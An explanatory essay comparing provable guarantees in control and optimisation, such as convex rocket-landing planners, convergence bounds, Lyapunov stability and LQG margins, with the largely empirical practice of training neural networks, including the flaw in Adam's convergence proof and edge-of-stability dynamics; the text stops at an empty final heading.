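# Formal verification and provable guarantees in machine learning compared with engineering practice

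## Two ways to make a system reliable

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property. Engineers in some fields, chiefly optimisation and control (the design of devices that steer other devices, from thermostats to autopilots), often choose methods that come with such proofs, and sometimes they also prove that the software carries out the method correctly. In machine learning, where programs get their behaviour from data, people mostly try many designs, measure how each one performs and keep what scores best. Both practices have produced systems that work, but they differ in what people can claim about untested cases, which matters most where a single failure would be serious.

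### A rocket that plans its own landing

A rocket that lands on its engine has to reach the pad from wherever it is and arrive upright with no speed left. *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets*, by SpaceX's Blackmore, explains that the company's reusable Falcon 9 must reach zero speed exactly at zero altitude. If it stops too high up, it starts to climb again and can only cut its engines and fall. The onboard computer has a fraction of a second to work out a path. The rocket crashes if the computer finds no path in time, and it may also run out of propellant and crash if the path is wasteful.

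Engineers write this task as an optimisation problem. They specify a quantity to minimise (such as fuel), the equations of motion that relate thrust to position and speed, the limits the rocket must respect on the way, and where it must start and end. Problems of this kind are generally unsuitable for a flight computer because, as *Convex Optimization for Trajectory Generation* (Malyuta, Reynolds and colleagues, 2021) points out, general-purpose solvers are not guaranteed to find a solution, or even to show that none exists.

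Path planning comes with guarantees when the problem is convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and a function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. When the function being minimised and the set of allowed paths are both convex, any local minimum is also the lowest point overall. A solver then either finds the best path or produces a certificate that no path exists, which anyone can check without trusting the solver. Engineers can also work out beforehand the most arithmetic the solver will need. That bound is valuable on spacecraft, where processors can be old. The Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021 with a processor of twenty-year-old design. Engineers turned to convex optimisation for landings because they needed guaranteed convergence in real time, according to *A Survey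 on Convex Optimization for Guidance and Control of Vehicular Systems* (2023).

The landing problem is not convex as it stands because the engine has both a maximum thrust, ρmax, and a minimum, ρmin, below which combustion becomes unstable. If the permitted thrusts are drawn as arrows from one point, their tips fill a ring with a hole in the middle. A straight line from one side of the ring to the other crosses the hole, so the set of permitted thrusts is not convex.

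The repair is called lossless convexification. Engineers add a new variable σ to represent the size of the thrust. They require σ to be at least ρmin, require the actual thrust ‖u‖ to be at most σ and at most ρmax, and calculate fuel use from σ. The new problem is convex, but it also permits thrusts inside the hole, which no engine can deliver. Malyuta and colleagues set out a theorem that ‖u‖ equals σ at the best solution of the new problem, so that solution uses no thrusts inside the hole and is also the best solution of the original problem. The basic version of the theorem requires, among other conditions, that the equations of motion be linear and that some history of thrusts can take the rocket from any state to any other.

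*Automated Custom Code Generation for Embedded, Real-time Second Order Cone Programming*, by Dueri, Zhang and Açikmeşe, describes a program that brought this mathematics on board by generating a solver in C tailored to the landing problem. The solver steered a NASA test rocket in three flights. According to the paper, engineers had until then mostly kept optimisation on the ground because they did not think it was reliable enough to run unattended. *Convex Optimization-based Trajectory Planning and Control* (Açıkmeşe, 2024) lists SpaceX's rockets and planned lunar landers among the vehicles that rely on convex optimisation, and Blackmore confirms that SpaceX uses it in flight. It is less clear whether SpaceX uses this particular theorem. Malyuta and colleagues, who developed the method, only hypothesise that the Falcon 9 algorithm is closely related to it.

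### A network that learns from examples

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers. For example, a small network that sorts images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels by 28, takes the 784 brightness values as input. Fifteen middle units each compute a weighted sum of all 784 values, add a constant, and pass the result through a fixed curve that squashes it to between 0 and 1. Ten output units, one per digit, do the same with the fifteen results, and the digit with the largest output is the answer. The multipliers and constants are the network's weights. This network has 11,935 of them, and once the layout is fixed they determine everything it does.

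Training finds the network's weights automatically. It starts from random numbers and searches for weights that make a loss function small. The loss measures how wrong the network is on a set of images with known answers. One common choice is the average squared difference between the network's outputs and their targets, which are 1 for the right digit and 0 for the other nine.

The usual way to search is gradient descent. For every weight, the computer works out how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. These slopes together are the gradient. It then moves each weight a little way downhill:

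new weight = old weight − step size × slope

It repeats this thousands of times, usually estimating the slopes from a small random batch of images to save time. If the steps are small enough and the slopes exact, each step lowers the loss. But a network's loss is not convex, so the search can settle in a local minimum that is not the lowest point.

A small training loss also doesn't establish how well the network will classify new images, so people keep some images out of training to test it. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and the test digits were written by different people than the training digits. The share of test images that the network classifies correctly is the main evidence that it works.

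Much of the design rests on the same sort of evidence. Four output units would be enough for ten digits, since four on–off values have sixteen combinations. People use ten because they can try both, and ten works better. There is also a plausible explanation, which is that the shapes in an image have more to do with "is this a 0?" than with the digits of a binary code. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners across the field still rely on training methods that came largely from trial and error, and that theory plays little part in their daily work. The paper lists four known ingredients: the architecture (the layout of the formula), the data, the task that the loss expresses and the learning rule. A researcher can also record every weight at every step. The difficulty, according to the paper, is the complexity of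 how these ingredients interact.

### The four links of a guarantee

A guarantee is a statement that a system has a property in every case covered by stated assumptions, or with a stated probability. For a machine with a computer in it, such a statement needs a chain of four links:

1. a specification, which is the property itself, written precisely enough for someone to prove or refute it;
2. a system model, the mathematical description of the system that the proof reasons about, such as a rocket's equations of motion;
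3. a method, with a proof that it meets the specification in that system model;
4. code that carries out the method.

Any link can fail while the other three hold. For example, a glideslope limit keeps a lander inside a cone above its target, and so clear of nearby terrain. If the engineers forget to specify it, the planned path may run through a hillside even though the equations are accurate, the solver finds the optimal path, and the code is correct.

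The fault can instead lie in the system model. Path planners for Mars can neglect the force of the air, but Blackmore notes that Earth's atmosphere is 100 times as dense, which makes that force the primary concern. If a planner designed for Mars were used on Earth, its path would be provably the best only under a model that neglects this force.

The method can fail if someone applies the σ trick to a vehicle that does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. The solver may then return a plan with thrusts below ρmin, which the engine cannot produce. The specification rules out these thrusts and the code follows the method, but the theorem does not guarantee that the method will meet the specification for this vehicle.

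The code generator that Dueri and colleagues built writes out much of the matrix arithmetic in full, with a line of C wherever two non-zero numbers interact and no logic to check them at run time. If a bug made the generator omit one of those lines, the program could still compile and finish on time, but it would steer the rocket along the solution to a different problem. A machine-checked proof about the code, where one exists, rules out this kind of error.

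The digit network runs into trouble much earlier in the chain. Nobody has precisely defined what makes an image a 9, so labelled examples stand in for the specification. There is also no system model of how people write; Simon and colleagues treat training data in general as samples from an unknown distribution. And there is no proof that gradient descent will find a good classifier. Even perfect code would not guarantee that the network classifies digits correctly.

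### What a proof covers and how strong the evidence is

Narrower properties of a network are easier to write down. *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025) motivates them with a network that classified a red traffic light as green after one pixel was changed. Local robustness rules this out. A trained network f is locally robust at an image x if a region R of images close to x contains no image y for which f(y) differs from f(x).

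A proof of local robustness applies to one trained network with one set of weights, and does not carry over if the network is trained further. It also does not show that the network is correct, since a network that gives x and everything nearby the same wrong label is still locally robust. The convexification theorem is about an algorithm, and holds for every rocket that meets its conditions, regardless of the flight software. A proof about code covers one program and all the inputs it accepts. None of these proofs can replace another. A proof that gradient descent converges would not show that the resulting network can tell red from green, and a proof that it can would not rule out bugs in the software that runs it.

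Evidence can differ in strength as well as in subject. The theorem and the robustness proof both hold for every case within their assumptions, but engineers often settle for a stated probability. Mission planners describe precision by a landing ellipse, the region where the vehicle will land with 99 per cent probability, and they pick a site where the whole ellipse is safe. For the Falcon 9, Blackmore gives the required precision as 10 metres on a drone ship and 30 metres at Cape Canaveral. One landing in a hundred may still fall outside the ellipse, and the probability is only as accurate as the assumptions about wind and air used to calculate it.

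Kwiatkowska likewise considers it too strict to demand that no misleading image exist. Her weaker version requires only that, given the training data, the probability that R contains an image with a different label is at most some small number ε. This probability is over the network's weights, because the network is Bayesian, and training it yields a range of plausible weights rather than a single setting. "99 per cent safe" would therefore mean 99 per cent of landings in the rocket's case and 99 per cent of plausible networks in Kwiatkowska's.

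A record of past success is weaker than either. The test rocket landed along computed paths in three flights, but a rocket that failed one flight in five would still succeed three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Ten thousand test digits make a much longer record, but only for digits like those in the collection. Deriving a stated probability from a record requires an assumption about how future cases resemble past ones.

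The two practices overlap more than the examples may suggest. Engineers who have proofs still test, because a theorem about the method doesn't show that the equations describe this rocket or that the code is right. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL, 2013) started one flight of the landing algorithm on a descent towards the wrong spot. About 90 feet into the descent, the software took over, computed a new path and brought the rocket down some 2,460 feet away. In the last flight of the campaign, the rocket first travelled diagonally away from its target to simulate a worst case, and the algorithm had to find a path that crossed over itself. Designing with proofs also takes craft. Malyuta and colleagues call the choice of formulation, approximation and solver "truly a mathematical art form" that depends heavily on the problem.

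Machine learning, which one side in a 2017 dispute called alchemy, does have some theory. Simon and colleagues point to scaling laws, formulas fitted to experiments that predict how performance improves with more data and computing power, and that help developers divide a computing budget. They also cite training algorithms motivated by theory, and rules for carrying hyperparameters (settings, such as the step size, that are chosen by people or a search rather than learned in training) from small networks to large ones. Such theory improves forecasts of how training will usually go. The mature theory that Simon and colleagues hope for would also favour accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds, but the landing rocket's computer depends on a worst-case bound.

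## Convergence proofs in optimisation and in neural network training

### A bound that holds before the run

The landing rocket can depend on its solver because mathematicians have proved upper limits on the computation needed to solve a convex problem. The simplest such proof concerns gradient descent, the method that trains the digit network, applied to a smooth convex function.

If a convex function has a slope at every point, the tangent at any point lies on or below the whole graph, so a point where the slope is zero must be a lowest point. Smoothness limits how fast the slope can change. A function is smooth with constant L if moving a distance d changes the gradient by at most L × d. For a convex function of one variable, this means the curvature (the second derivative) never exceeds L. The function 5x² has curvature 10 everywhere, so its L is 10. The curvature of x⁴ is 12x², which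 grows without limit, so no single L works for the whole line.

Suppose gradient descent starts at x₀ and takes steps of size 1/L. After k steps it has reached a point xₖ for which

f(xₖ) − f(x\*) ≤ L‖x₀ − x\*‖² / (2k)

where x\* is a lowest point. The left side is the gap that remains between the current value and the lowest one. On the right, ‖x₀ − x\*‖ is the distance from the start to x\*. L appears in the numerator because a more sharply curved function forces shorter steps. With L = 10 and a starting distance of 3, the bound is 45/k, so 4,500 steps are enough to bring the gap down to 0.01. Nobody knows x\* beforehand, but an upper limit on the distance will do, and the limits on the variables often supply one. The number of variables does not appear at all.

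The proof uses smoothness and convexity in turn. Smoothness implies that a step of size η lowers the function by at least

η(1 − Lη/2) × ‖gradient‖²

which is positive whenever η is below 2/L and the gradient is not zero. This is the descent lemma. Convexity implies that the gap at any point is at most the length of the gradient times the distance to x\*. Together, for steps of size 1/L, they show that the gap after each step is at most L/2 times the amount by which that step reduced the squared distance to x\*. Those reductions can't add up to more than the squared distance at the start, so the k gaps add up to at most L/2 times that figure. The gaps never grow, so the last is no larger than their average, which gives the bound.

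### Checking an answer after the run

The bound is a convergence guarantee, available before anyone runs the method. A certificate comes after the run and concerns one answer. Take this linear programme, an optimisation problem in which everything is a weighted sum:

maximise 3x + 2y, subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

A solver returns x = 3 and y = 1, where the objective 3x + 2y equals 11, together with the multipliers 2 and 1. Multiplying the first constraint by 2 and the second by 1, then adding them, gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11. No permitted point can therefore exceed 11, and (3, 1) reaches it. This check takes one line of arithmetic, even if the solver ran for hours or its code was never verified.

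Finding the best multipliers is itself an optimisation problem, called the dual. Any non-negative multipliers a and b prove an upper bound of 4a + 3b, provided the combined constraint counts x at least three times (a + b ≥ 3) and y at least twice (a ≥ 2). Choosing a = 3 and b = 0 proves an upper bound of 12, while the best choice proves 11. The difference between the bound and the value of the solver's answer is the duality gap, and a gap of zero proves the answer optimal. Every linear programme with an optimal solution has multipliers that close the gap. Other convex problems also have them under mild conditions, such as the existence of a point that strictly satisfies every inequality. *Customized Interior-Point Methods Solver for Embedded Real-Time Convex Optimization* (Jang and Lee, 2025) describes a solver that computes an answer and its multipliers together, driving the gap towards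 zero.

Multipliers can also show that a problem has no solution. If the example also had the constraint x + y ≥ 5, combining it with x + y ≤ 4 would give 5 ≤ 4. This matters in flight because a landing problem can become infeasible for some choices of flight time, and Jang and Lee point out that some embedded solvers then fail to converge. Their solver adds two variables, τ and κ, to form a slightly larger problem that always has a solution. If τ is positive, dividing the solution by τ gives the optimum of the original problem, and if κ is positive, the solution contains a certificate of infeasibility.

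A trained network's loss has no comparable certificate that it is close to the minimum. Because the loss isn't convex, the gradient and curvature at the point where training stops describe the loss only near that point. A dual problem can still be written down, but its best bound may lie far below the lowest loss that any weights achieve, so a gap can remain even if training finds the best weights.

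Complexity theory presents a deeper obstacle. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of just three on–off units can fit a given set of labelled examples. Suitable weights, if they exist, are a short proof that the network can fit the examples, but if none exist, there is in general no short proof that it cannot, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Convex problems are the exception. Chari (2026), in *Structure-Exploiting and Accelerated Methods for Convex Optimization*, describes convex optimisation as a mature and reliable technology, and optimisation problems in general as intractable.

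Zero training loss is a special case in which a network's weights are provably optimal, because a squared-error loss can't be negative. Large networks sometimes come very close to zero. But this proves only that the network fits its training images. If the loss levels off at 0.3, that number doesn't show whether other weights would reach 0.1.

### Fast methods with bad bounds

Convergence proofs can be a poor guide to which method to use. The best-known case concerns linear programmes, whose permitted points form a region with flat sides. If there is an optimum, some corner attains it. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves from corner to neighbouring corner as long as the value improves. In the example above, it can start at (0, 0), where the value is 0, then move to (3, 0), where it is 9, and to (3, 1), where it is 11. It stops there because the only other neighbour,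 (0, 4), has value 8.

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which the simplex method, using Dantzig's rule for choosing the next corner, visits every corner of the region. The region is a squashed cube in n dimensions, so it has 2ⁿ corners, which is over a thousand trillion for 50 variables. Theorists usually call a method efficient if its worst-case work grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, and by that standard simplex is inefficient. In practice it typically visits only a few times as many corners as there are constraints.

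The ellipsoid method has the opposite record. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that it solves every linear programme in polynomial time. It keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that must contain the answer, cuts it in half through the centre, discards the half that can't contain the answer and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. With 100 variables, each step shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by only about half a per cent. Halving its width in every direction means dividing its volume by 2¹⁰⁰, which takes about 14,000 steps. Every central cut shrinks the volume by the same fraction, so the method never does much better than its bound, even on easy problems.

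People therefore used simplex for decades without a theorem that explained its speed. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng supplied one in 2001 with smoothed analysis, which takes the worst possible problem and adds a little random noise to its numbers. They proved that, for one version of simplex, the expected number of steps grows only polynomially with the problem size and the inverse of the noise level. The slow cases disappear under small random changes, and data from real measurements always contain some noise.

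Engineers can now use a method that is fast and has a good bound. Interior-point methods, which move through the inside of the region instead of along its edges, have polynomial bounds, and Jang and Lee report that they reach high precision in a number of iterations that hardly depends on the problem's size. Still, the history of simplex is a reason for caution in judging a widely used training method by a bad worst case.

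### The flaw in Adam's proof

Adam is the most popular method for training networks. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, count nearly 250,000 citations of the 2015 paper in which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced it. It adapts the step size for each weight separately by keeping two running averages, m of recent gradients g and v of their squares:

m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

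v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

new weight = old weight − α × m / √v

The settings β₁ and β₂, both between 0 and 1, determine how slowly old gradients lose influence. Dividing by √v keeps a weight moving at a reasonable pace even if its gradients are usually small.

Kingma and Ba's paper included a convergence proof. Because training uses a different batch of data at each step, the proof gives each step t its own convex function fₜ. At step t, the method picks xₜ and incurs the loss fₜ(xₜ). Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed x. Kingma and Ba claimed to prove that the average regret per step shrinks to zero.

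Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, refuted this with a problem that has one variable, x, confined to the interval from −1 to 1. The gradient is some number C above 2 at every third step and −1 at the other two. Over three steps the losses add up to (C − 2)x, so the best fixed choice is x = −1. They set β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²). With C = 3, β₂ is 0.1, and v soon settles into a cycle:

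| Gradient | v after the update | Movement of x, in units of α |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.07 | +0.97 |

The large gradient points in the right direction, but it also increases v, which cancels most of the gradient's size. By the time the small gradients arrive, the large gradient's contribution to v has mostly decayed. Each cycle therefore moves x by a net 0.68 in the wrong direction until it reaches +1, the end of the interval and the worst point in it. Plain gradient descent would move by −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 per cycle and reach the optimum. Adam's regret grows by at least 2C − 4 every three steps, which is 2 here, so its average regret never shrinks to zero.

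The published proof assumed that the effective step size α/√v never grows from one step to the next. In the example, it roughly doubles right after each large gradient. The example's β₂ = 0.1 is unusual, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, Adam fails on some convex problem. The usual settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, satisfy that condition.

They proposed a fix, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far. In the example, v then stays near 8.2, the two small gradients move x by only 0.35 each, and x drifts towards −1 as it should. AMSGrad also did better than Adam in their tests on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs. Phuong and Phong (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that the original proof treated unequal hyperparameters as equal, and gave a new proof. The theorem also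 covers only convex losses. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives a simple non-convex problem on which AMSGrad can end up at a local maximum.

Practitioners largely stayed with Adam, and they had fair reasons to. Adam kept working, even with settings that the theorem covers. Heilman and Mohanty list the published settings for the language models BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, and all four fall in the range where some problem is proven to keep Adam from converging. AMSGrad's guarantee also didn't cover what practitioners were doing, since it required convex losses and steps that shrink over time. Reddi and colleagues themselves used a constant step size in their neural network tests.

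Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* that the counterexample to Adam's convergence uses a problem constructed after β₁ and β₂ are fixed, whereas practitioners tune these settings for a problem they already have. For a fixed class of problems with a fixed number of batches, they proved that Adam approaches points of zero slope if β₂ is large enough and β₁ < √β₂. How close it gets depends on how much the gradients vary between batches. If β₂ is too small, Adam can diverge to infinity on some problem in the class. When they tried 2,500 combinations of settings, large β₂ worked well for almost every β₁. The guarantee applies to unmodified Adam, but a point of zero slope need not be a good network, and the threshold for β₂ depends on the problem.

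Heilman and Mohanty have since extended the counterexample to every β₁ and β₂ below 1, and to several relatives of Adam, including AdamW and the newer Muon. They use gradients of 2 + δ, −1 and −1, where δ is a small number that depends on the settings. The theorem closes a gap in the mathematics, but it does not show that the failure does much harm in practice. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, their formulas require δ to be below roughly 0.00005. Adam still goes to the wrong end of the interval, but the function is so nearly flat that the average regret is under 0.00004 per step.

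### Training at the edge of stability

Critics of Adam, a popular optimiser, found a problem on which it fails. Plain gradient descent does train neural networks, but it is hard to explain why. The loss isn't convex, but the descent lemma doesn't require convexity. It guarantees that the loss falls at every step as long as the curvature along the path stays below 2/η, where η is the step size. This was the natural explanation for why training works.

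The limit of 2/η is easiest to see on a quadratic bowl. If the curvature in some direction is a, each step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom in that direction by 1 − ηa. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bowl with curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. With a step size of 0.09, the multipliers are −0.8 and 0.91, so both distances shrink, although each step crosses the bottom in the steep direction. With 0.11, they are −1.2 and 0.89, so the distance in the steep direction grows by a fifth at every step and is 38 times as large after 20 steps.

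The steepest curvature of a network's loss at any point is called the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). Cohen and colleagues measured it while training networks by gradient descent on the full training set. In one run, they trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 0.01, which puts the stability limit, 2 divided by the step size, at 200. The sharpness rose until it crossed 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, more widely each time, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped. On a quadratic bowl, the swings would have kept growing, but here they stopped. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss continued to fall over the long run, with frequent short rises. The same thing happened across many architectures and tasks. When the researchers cut the step size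 from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through another run, the sharpness climbed again until it reached the new limit of 300.

They called this regime the edge of stability. It undermines the natural explanation, because the descent lemma no longer guarantees that the loss will fall. A small enough step size would restore the guarantee, but training would then take unreasonably many steps. For one standard image network on CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the researchers followed the slope in near-infinitesimal steps. The starting value would permit step sizes up to 0.32, but the peak only up to 0.0009. Even on the small network, a step size that stayed within the limit throughout needed 3,700 steps to do what a larger one did in 1,000.

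Researchers now understand fairly well why the swings don't grow indefinitely. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) traced this to the third-order terms of the loss, which describe how curvature varies and which the standard analysis leaves out. For example, a valley that is narrow at one end and wide at the other can have height ½s(z)x², where x is the position across the valley, z is the position along it and s(z) is the curvature at z. The slope along the valley is then ½s′(z)x², which is zero at x = 0. But when x swings between the walls, x² is positive on both sides, so every swing pushes z towards the wide end, where the curvature is lower. Once the curvature drops below 2/η, the swings die down, the sharpness starts to rise again, and the cycle repeats.

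Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this mechanism into numerical predictions. They derived a differential equation, the central flow, for the path with the swings averaged out. The loss falls steadily along this path, and the swings cause the short rises in the measured loss. The equation closely predicted the smoothed loss curves of several practical architectures, both for gradient descent and for RMSProp, which is essentially Adam with β₁ = 0. This is strong evidence that the mechanism is right, but it isn't a guarantee like the 1/k bound, because the derivation is informal and its support is experimental. *Edge Flow* (2026) restores some of the detail with a continuous-time model that also reproduces the loss spikes and the oscillation of the sharpness.

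Why sharpness rises is much less clear. Simon and colleagues report proofs that it rises in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear activation functions, but no quantitative explanation that fits realistic networks. Nor does sharpness always rise. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that it rose less in wide networks, in shallow ones and on easy tasks, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites experiments in which the step size, the width and the initial weights determine whether it rises or falls.

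Most of this work also concerns training on the full data set at every step, which hardly anyone does in practice. With small random batches, the sharpness does not level off at 2/η, although step size and batch size still influence it strongly. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) warns that the sharpness of the full loss can mislead on its own in this setting. According to *The Road Taken* (2026), different optimisers settle at sharpness values that deviate systematically from the standard prediction, and a revised measure removes most of the discrepancy.

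The phenomenon appears to matter for large language models. Calculating the exact sharpness of such a model takes too much computation, but *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) introduces a substitute that needs fewer than ten evaluations of the loss, and uses it to show rising sharpness in a model with 7 billion parameters. Developers usually shrink the step size during training, which raises the limit of 2/η and leaves room for the sharpness to increase. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) tested this on saved versions of five language models by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. The models became more sensitive as training progressed. The paper links this to a practical problem with later fine-tuning on new tasks, where the internal features of a sharper model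 shift more.

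## Stability proofs in control and the system model they assume

### A controller and its Lyapunov function

Gradient descent on a quadratic function multiplies the distance from the minimum by a fixed number at every step, and it converges if that number lies between −1 and 1. Control engineers use much the same mathematics to control a machine. The distance becomes an error in temperature, heading or altitude, and the engineer chooses part of the multiplier.

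Take a system whose state is a single number x, its deviation from a target. At each step

next x = a·x + u

where u is the control action and a describes what the system does on its own. With a = 1.2 and no control, every deviation grows by a fifth per step. Feedback means calculating u from a measurement of x. The rule u = −0.7x turns the equation into next x = 0.5x, so the deviation halves each time. The controller and the system it acts on form a closed loop, and this one is stable. A state that starts near the target stays near it and, in the stronger sense that engineers usually want, also returns to it.

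Most systems have several interacting variables and no single multiplier to inspect. In 1892 Aleksandr Lyapunov published a method for proving stability without solving the system's equations. It uses a function V, now called a Lyapunov function, that assigns a number to every state. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and each step from a state other than the target lowers it. If V is also continuous and grows without limit far from the target, the state must approach the target from any starting point. In the example, V = x² works because halving x cuts x² by 75 per cent.

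Distance from the target does not always work as a Lyapunov function, because a stable system can move away from the target before converging to it. Suppose the target is the origin, next x = 0.5x + 2y and next y = 0.5y. The state (0, 1) moves to (2, 0.5), about twice as far from the origin, although the system is stable. The function x² + 10y² falls from 10 to 6.5 on that step and to about 4.6 on the next, and algebra shows that it falls from every state except the origin. For linear systems, engineers find such a function by solving a matrix equation. Nonlinear systems have no general method, and some researchers now train neural networks to serve as Lyapunov functions. A proposed function certifies stability once someone has proved that it meets the Lyapunov conditions.

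### How wrong the model can be

The value a = 1.2 comes from physics or measurement, so it is never exact. The rule u = −0.7x multiplies the deviation by a − 0.7, so V = x² falls for any a between −0.3 and 1.7. If the true value is 1.8, the multiplier is 1.1 and V grows by 21 per cent per step. The proof for a = 1.2 is still correct, but it does not apply to that system.

A robustness margin is the amount of error in the system model that the closed loop can tolerate. Here a can be up to 0.5 higher than the engineers believe. Engineers often state a gain margin instead, which measures tolerance for changes in the strength of the control action. If the actuator delivers m times the intended u, the multiplier is 1.2 − 0.7m, and the loop is stable for m between about 0.29 and 3.14. It therefore stays stable if the actuator loses 70 per cent of its strength, but not if it loses 80 per cent. A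 phase margin measures tolerance for delay, as a fraction of a cycle. Delay can destabilise the loop because feedback that arrives half a cycle late pushes an oscillation in the direction it is already going.

A proof of stability doesn't guarantee a useful margin. The rule u = −0.21x is also provably stable, because its multiplier is 0.99, but the system becomes unstable if a is 1.22.

### Planning again at every step

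Real actuators have limits. If u must stay between −1 and 1, the rule −0.7x gives a value outside that range whenever x exceeds 1.43. At x = 5, even the strongest correction, u = −1, only holds the system in place, since 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5, and beyond that point no allowed u can bring it back.

Model predictive control handles limits by planning. At each step, the computer uses the system model to predict the next H states and chooses the H control actions that minimise an objective function while respecting every limit. It applies only the first action, measures the new state and plans again. If the model is linear and the objective and limits are convex, finding each plan is a convex optimisation problem, so the guarantees of convex optimisation apply.

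But a sequence of optimal plans can still lead to failure. A car that plans two seconds ahead may accelerate towards a wall three seconds away, because the wall lies beyond the end of the plan. By the time the wall falls within the plan, the car may be unable to stop before hitting it. A proof has to show that the planning problem stays feasible and that the loop is stable.

The usual remedy is to put conditions on the end of the plan. In the example, each step has a penalty of x² + u², the last state has an added penalty of twice its square, and the plan must end with x between −1.4 and 1.4. Within that range, the rule u = −0.7x respects the limit on u and halves x. If the computer has a plan that ends at z, one step later it can make another by dropping the action it has taken and adding u = −0.7z at the end. The new plan respects every limit and ends at 0.5z, inside the range, so the problem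 stays feasible.

The added step has a cost of z² + (0.7z)² = 1.49z², and the final cost falls from 2z² to 0.5z². The end of the plan therefore contributes 1.99z² instead of 2z², while the dropped step removes x² + u². The total cost falls at every step, and optimising again cannot raise it, so the cost of the best plan is a Lyapunov function.

The guarantee covers only states from which some plan reaches the final range in H steps. From x = 4 this takes eight steps at full control, so a seven-step planner finds no plan. The proof also assumes the model is exact. If a is really 1.25, full control can only hold the system at x = 4, since 1.25 × 4 − 1 = 4. It cannot bring the system back from 4.5, although the proof covers that state if H is large enough. The earlier margin for a, which went up to 1.7, ignored the limit on u.

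### What the landing theorem leaves to flight tests

The convexification theorem behind powered rocket landing is also about a plan. It shows that the solution of the convex problem uses the least fuel to land a rocket that obeys the equations of motion, but not that a real rocket will follow the planned path. Suppose the plan requires the engine's thrust to provide an upward acceleration of 12 metres per second squared for 20 seconds, but the engine delivers 1 per cent less thrust than commanded. If nothing corrects the error, the rocket finishes 24 metres below its planned path, falling 2.4 metres per second too fast. Either a second controller must steer it back or the computer must plan again from the rocket's actual position. Each kind of feedback needs its own stability argument, with its own assumptions about the engine, the sensors and the air.

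Flight tests had to establish that the solver finished in time on the onboard computer, that the model was close enough, and that the vehicle could track the planned trajectory. Dueri and colleagues report that onboard planning let the NASA test rocket fly more than 2.5 times as far sideways as before. To their knowledge, no vehicle of that size had previously depended on onboard convex optimisation for its safety. In *Verification and Validation of Convex Optimization Algorithms for Model Predictive Control*, Cohen, Feron and Garoche (2020) noted that the optimisers on board landing rockets still lacked the level of qualification required for civil aircraft and crewed rockets.

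### An optimal controller with no guaranteed margin

By the 1970s, engineers could calculate the best feedback rule for any linear system with a quadratic cost, provided they could measure every state variable. This rule, the linear-quadratic regulator, has generous stability margins. It stays stable if the control action is more than half its intended strength, and its phase margin is at least 60 degrees.

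Sensors usually measure only some of the variables. The standard solution, LQG, adds a Kalman filter, which runs the system model alongside the real system and uses the measurements to correct its estimates. The combination is provably stable and optimal for the assumed model and noise. It was an open question whether any of the regulator's margins carried over until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG has no guaranteed margins.

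His counterexample has two state variables and one sensor. The designer chooses q, the penalty on deviations relative to control effort, and σ, the assumed strength of the random disturbances. Let

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

If the control action is m times its intended strength, the loop can be stable only if m is below 1 + 1/(fd). When q and σ are both 60, f and d are both 10, so the loop is unstable if the actuator is more than 1 per cent too strong. When q and σ are both 9,600, the limit is 0.01 per cent. The limit never exceeds 6.25 per cent, even as q and σ shrink towards zero.

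The problem arises because the filter predicts the effect of each command as if m were exactly 1. Large values of q and σ make both the filter and the regulator react strongly, so a small error in that prediction has large effects. Doyle added that these same adjustments were often regarded in control folklore as ways to make a design less sensitive.

Doyle's result is consistent with the optimality theorem, which concerns a system that matches its model. It shows that no margin holds for all LQG controllers, but it doesn't show that they are usually fragile. Doyle advised testing the margins of each design. He also suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise, which sacrifices some optimality. In his example, if this noise enters only where the control action does, making it very strong restores nearly all of the regulator's margins.

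### Adaptive controllers and a neglected lag

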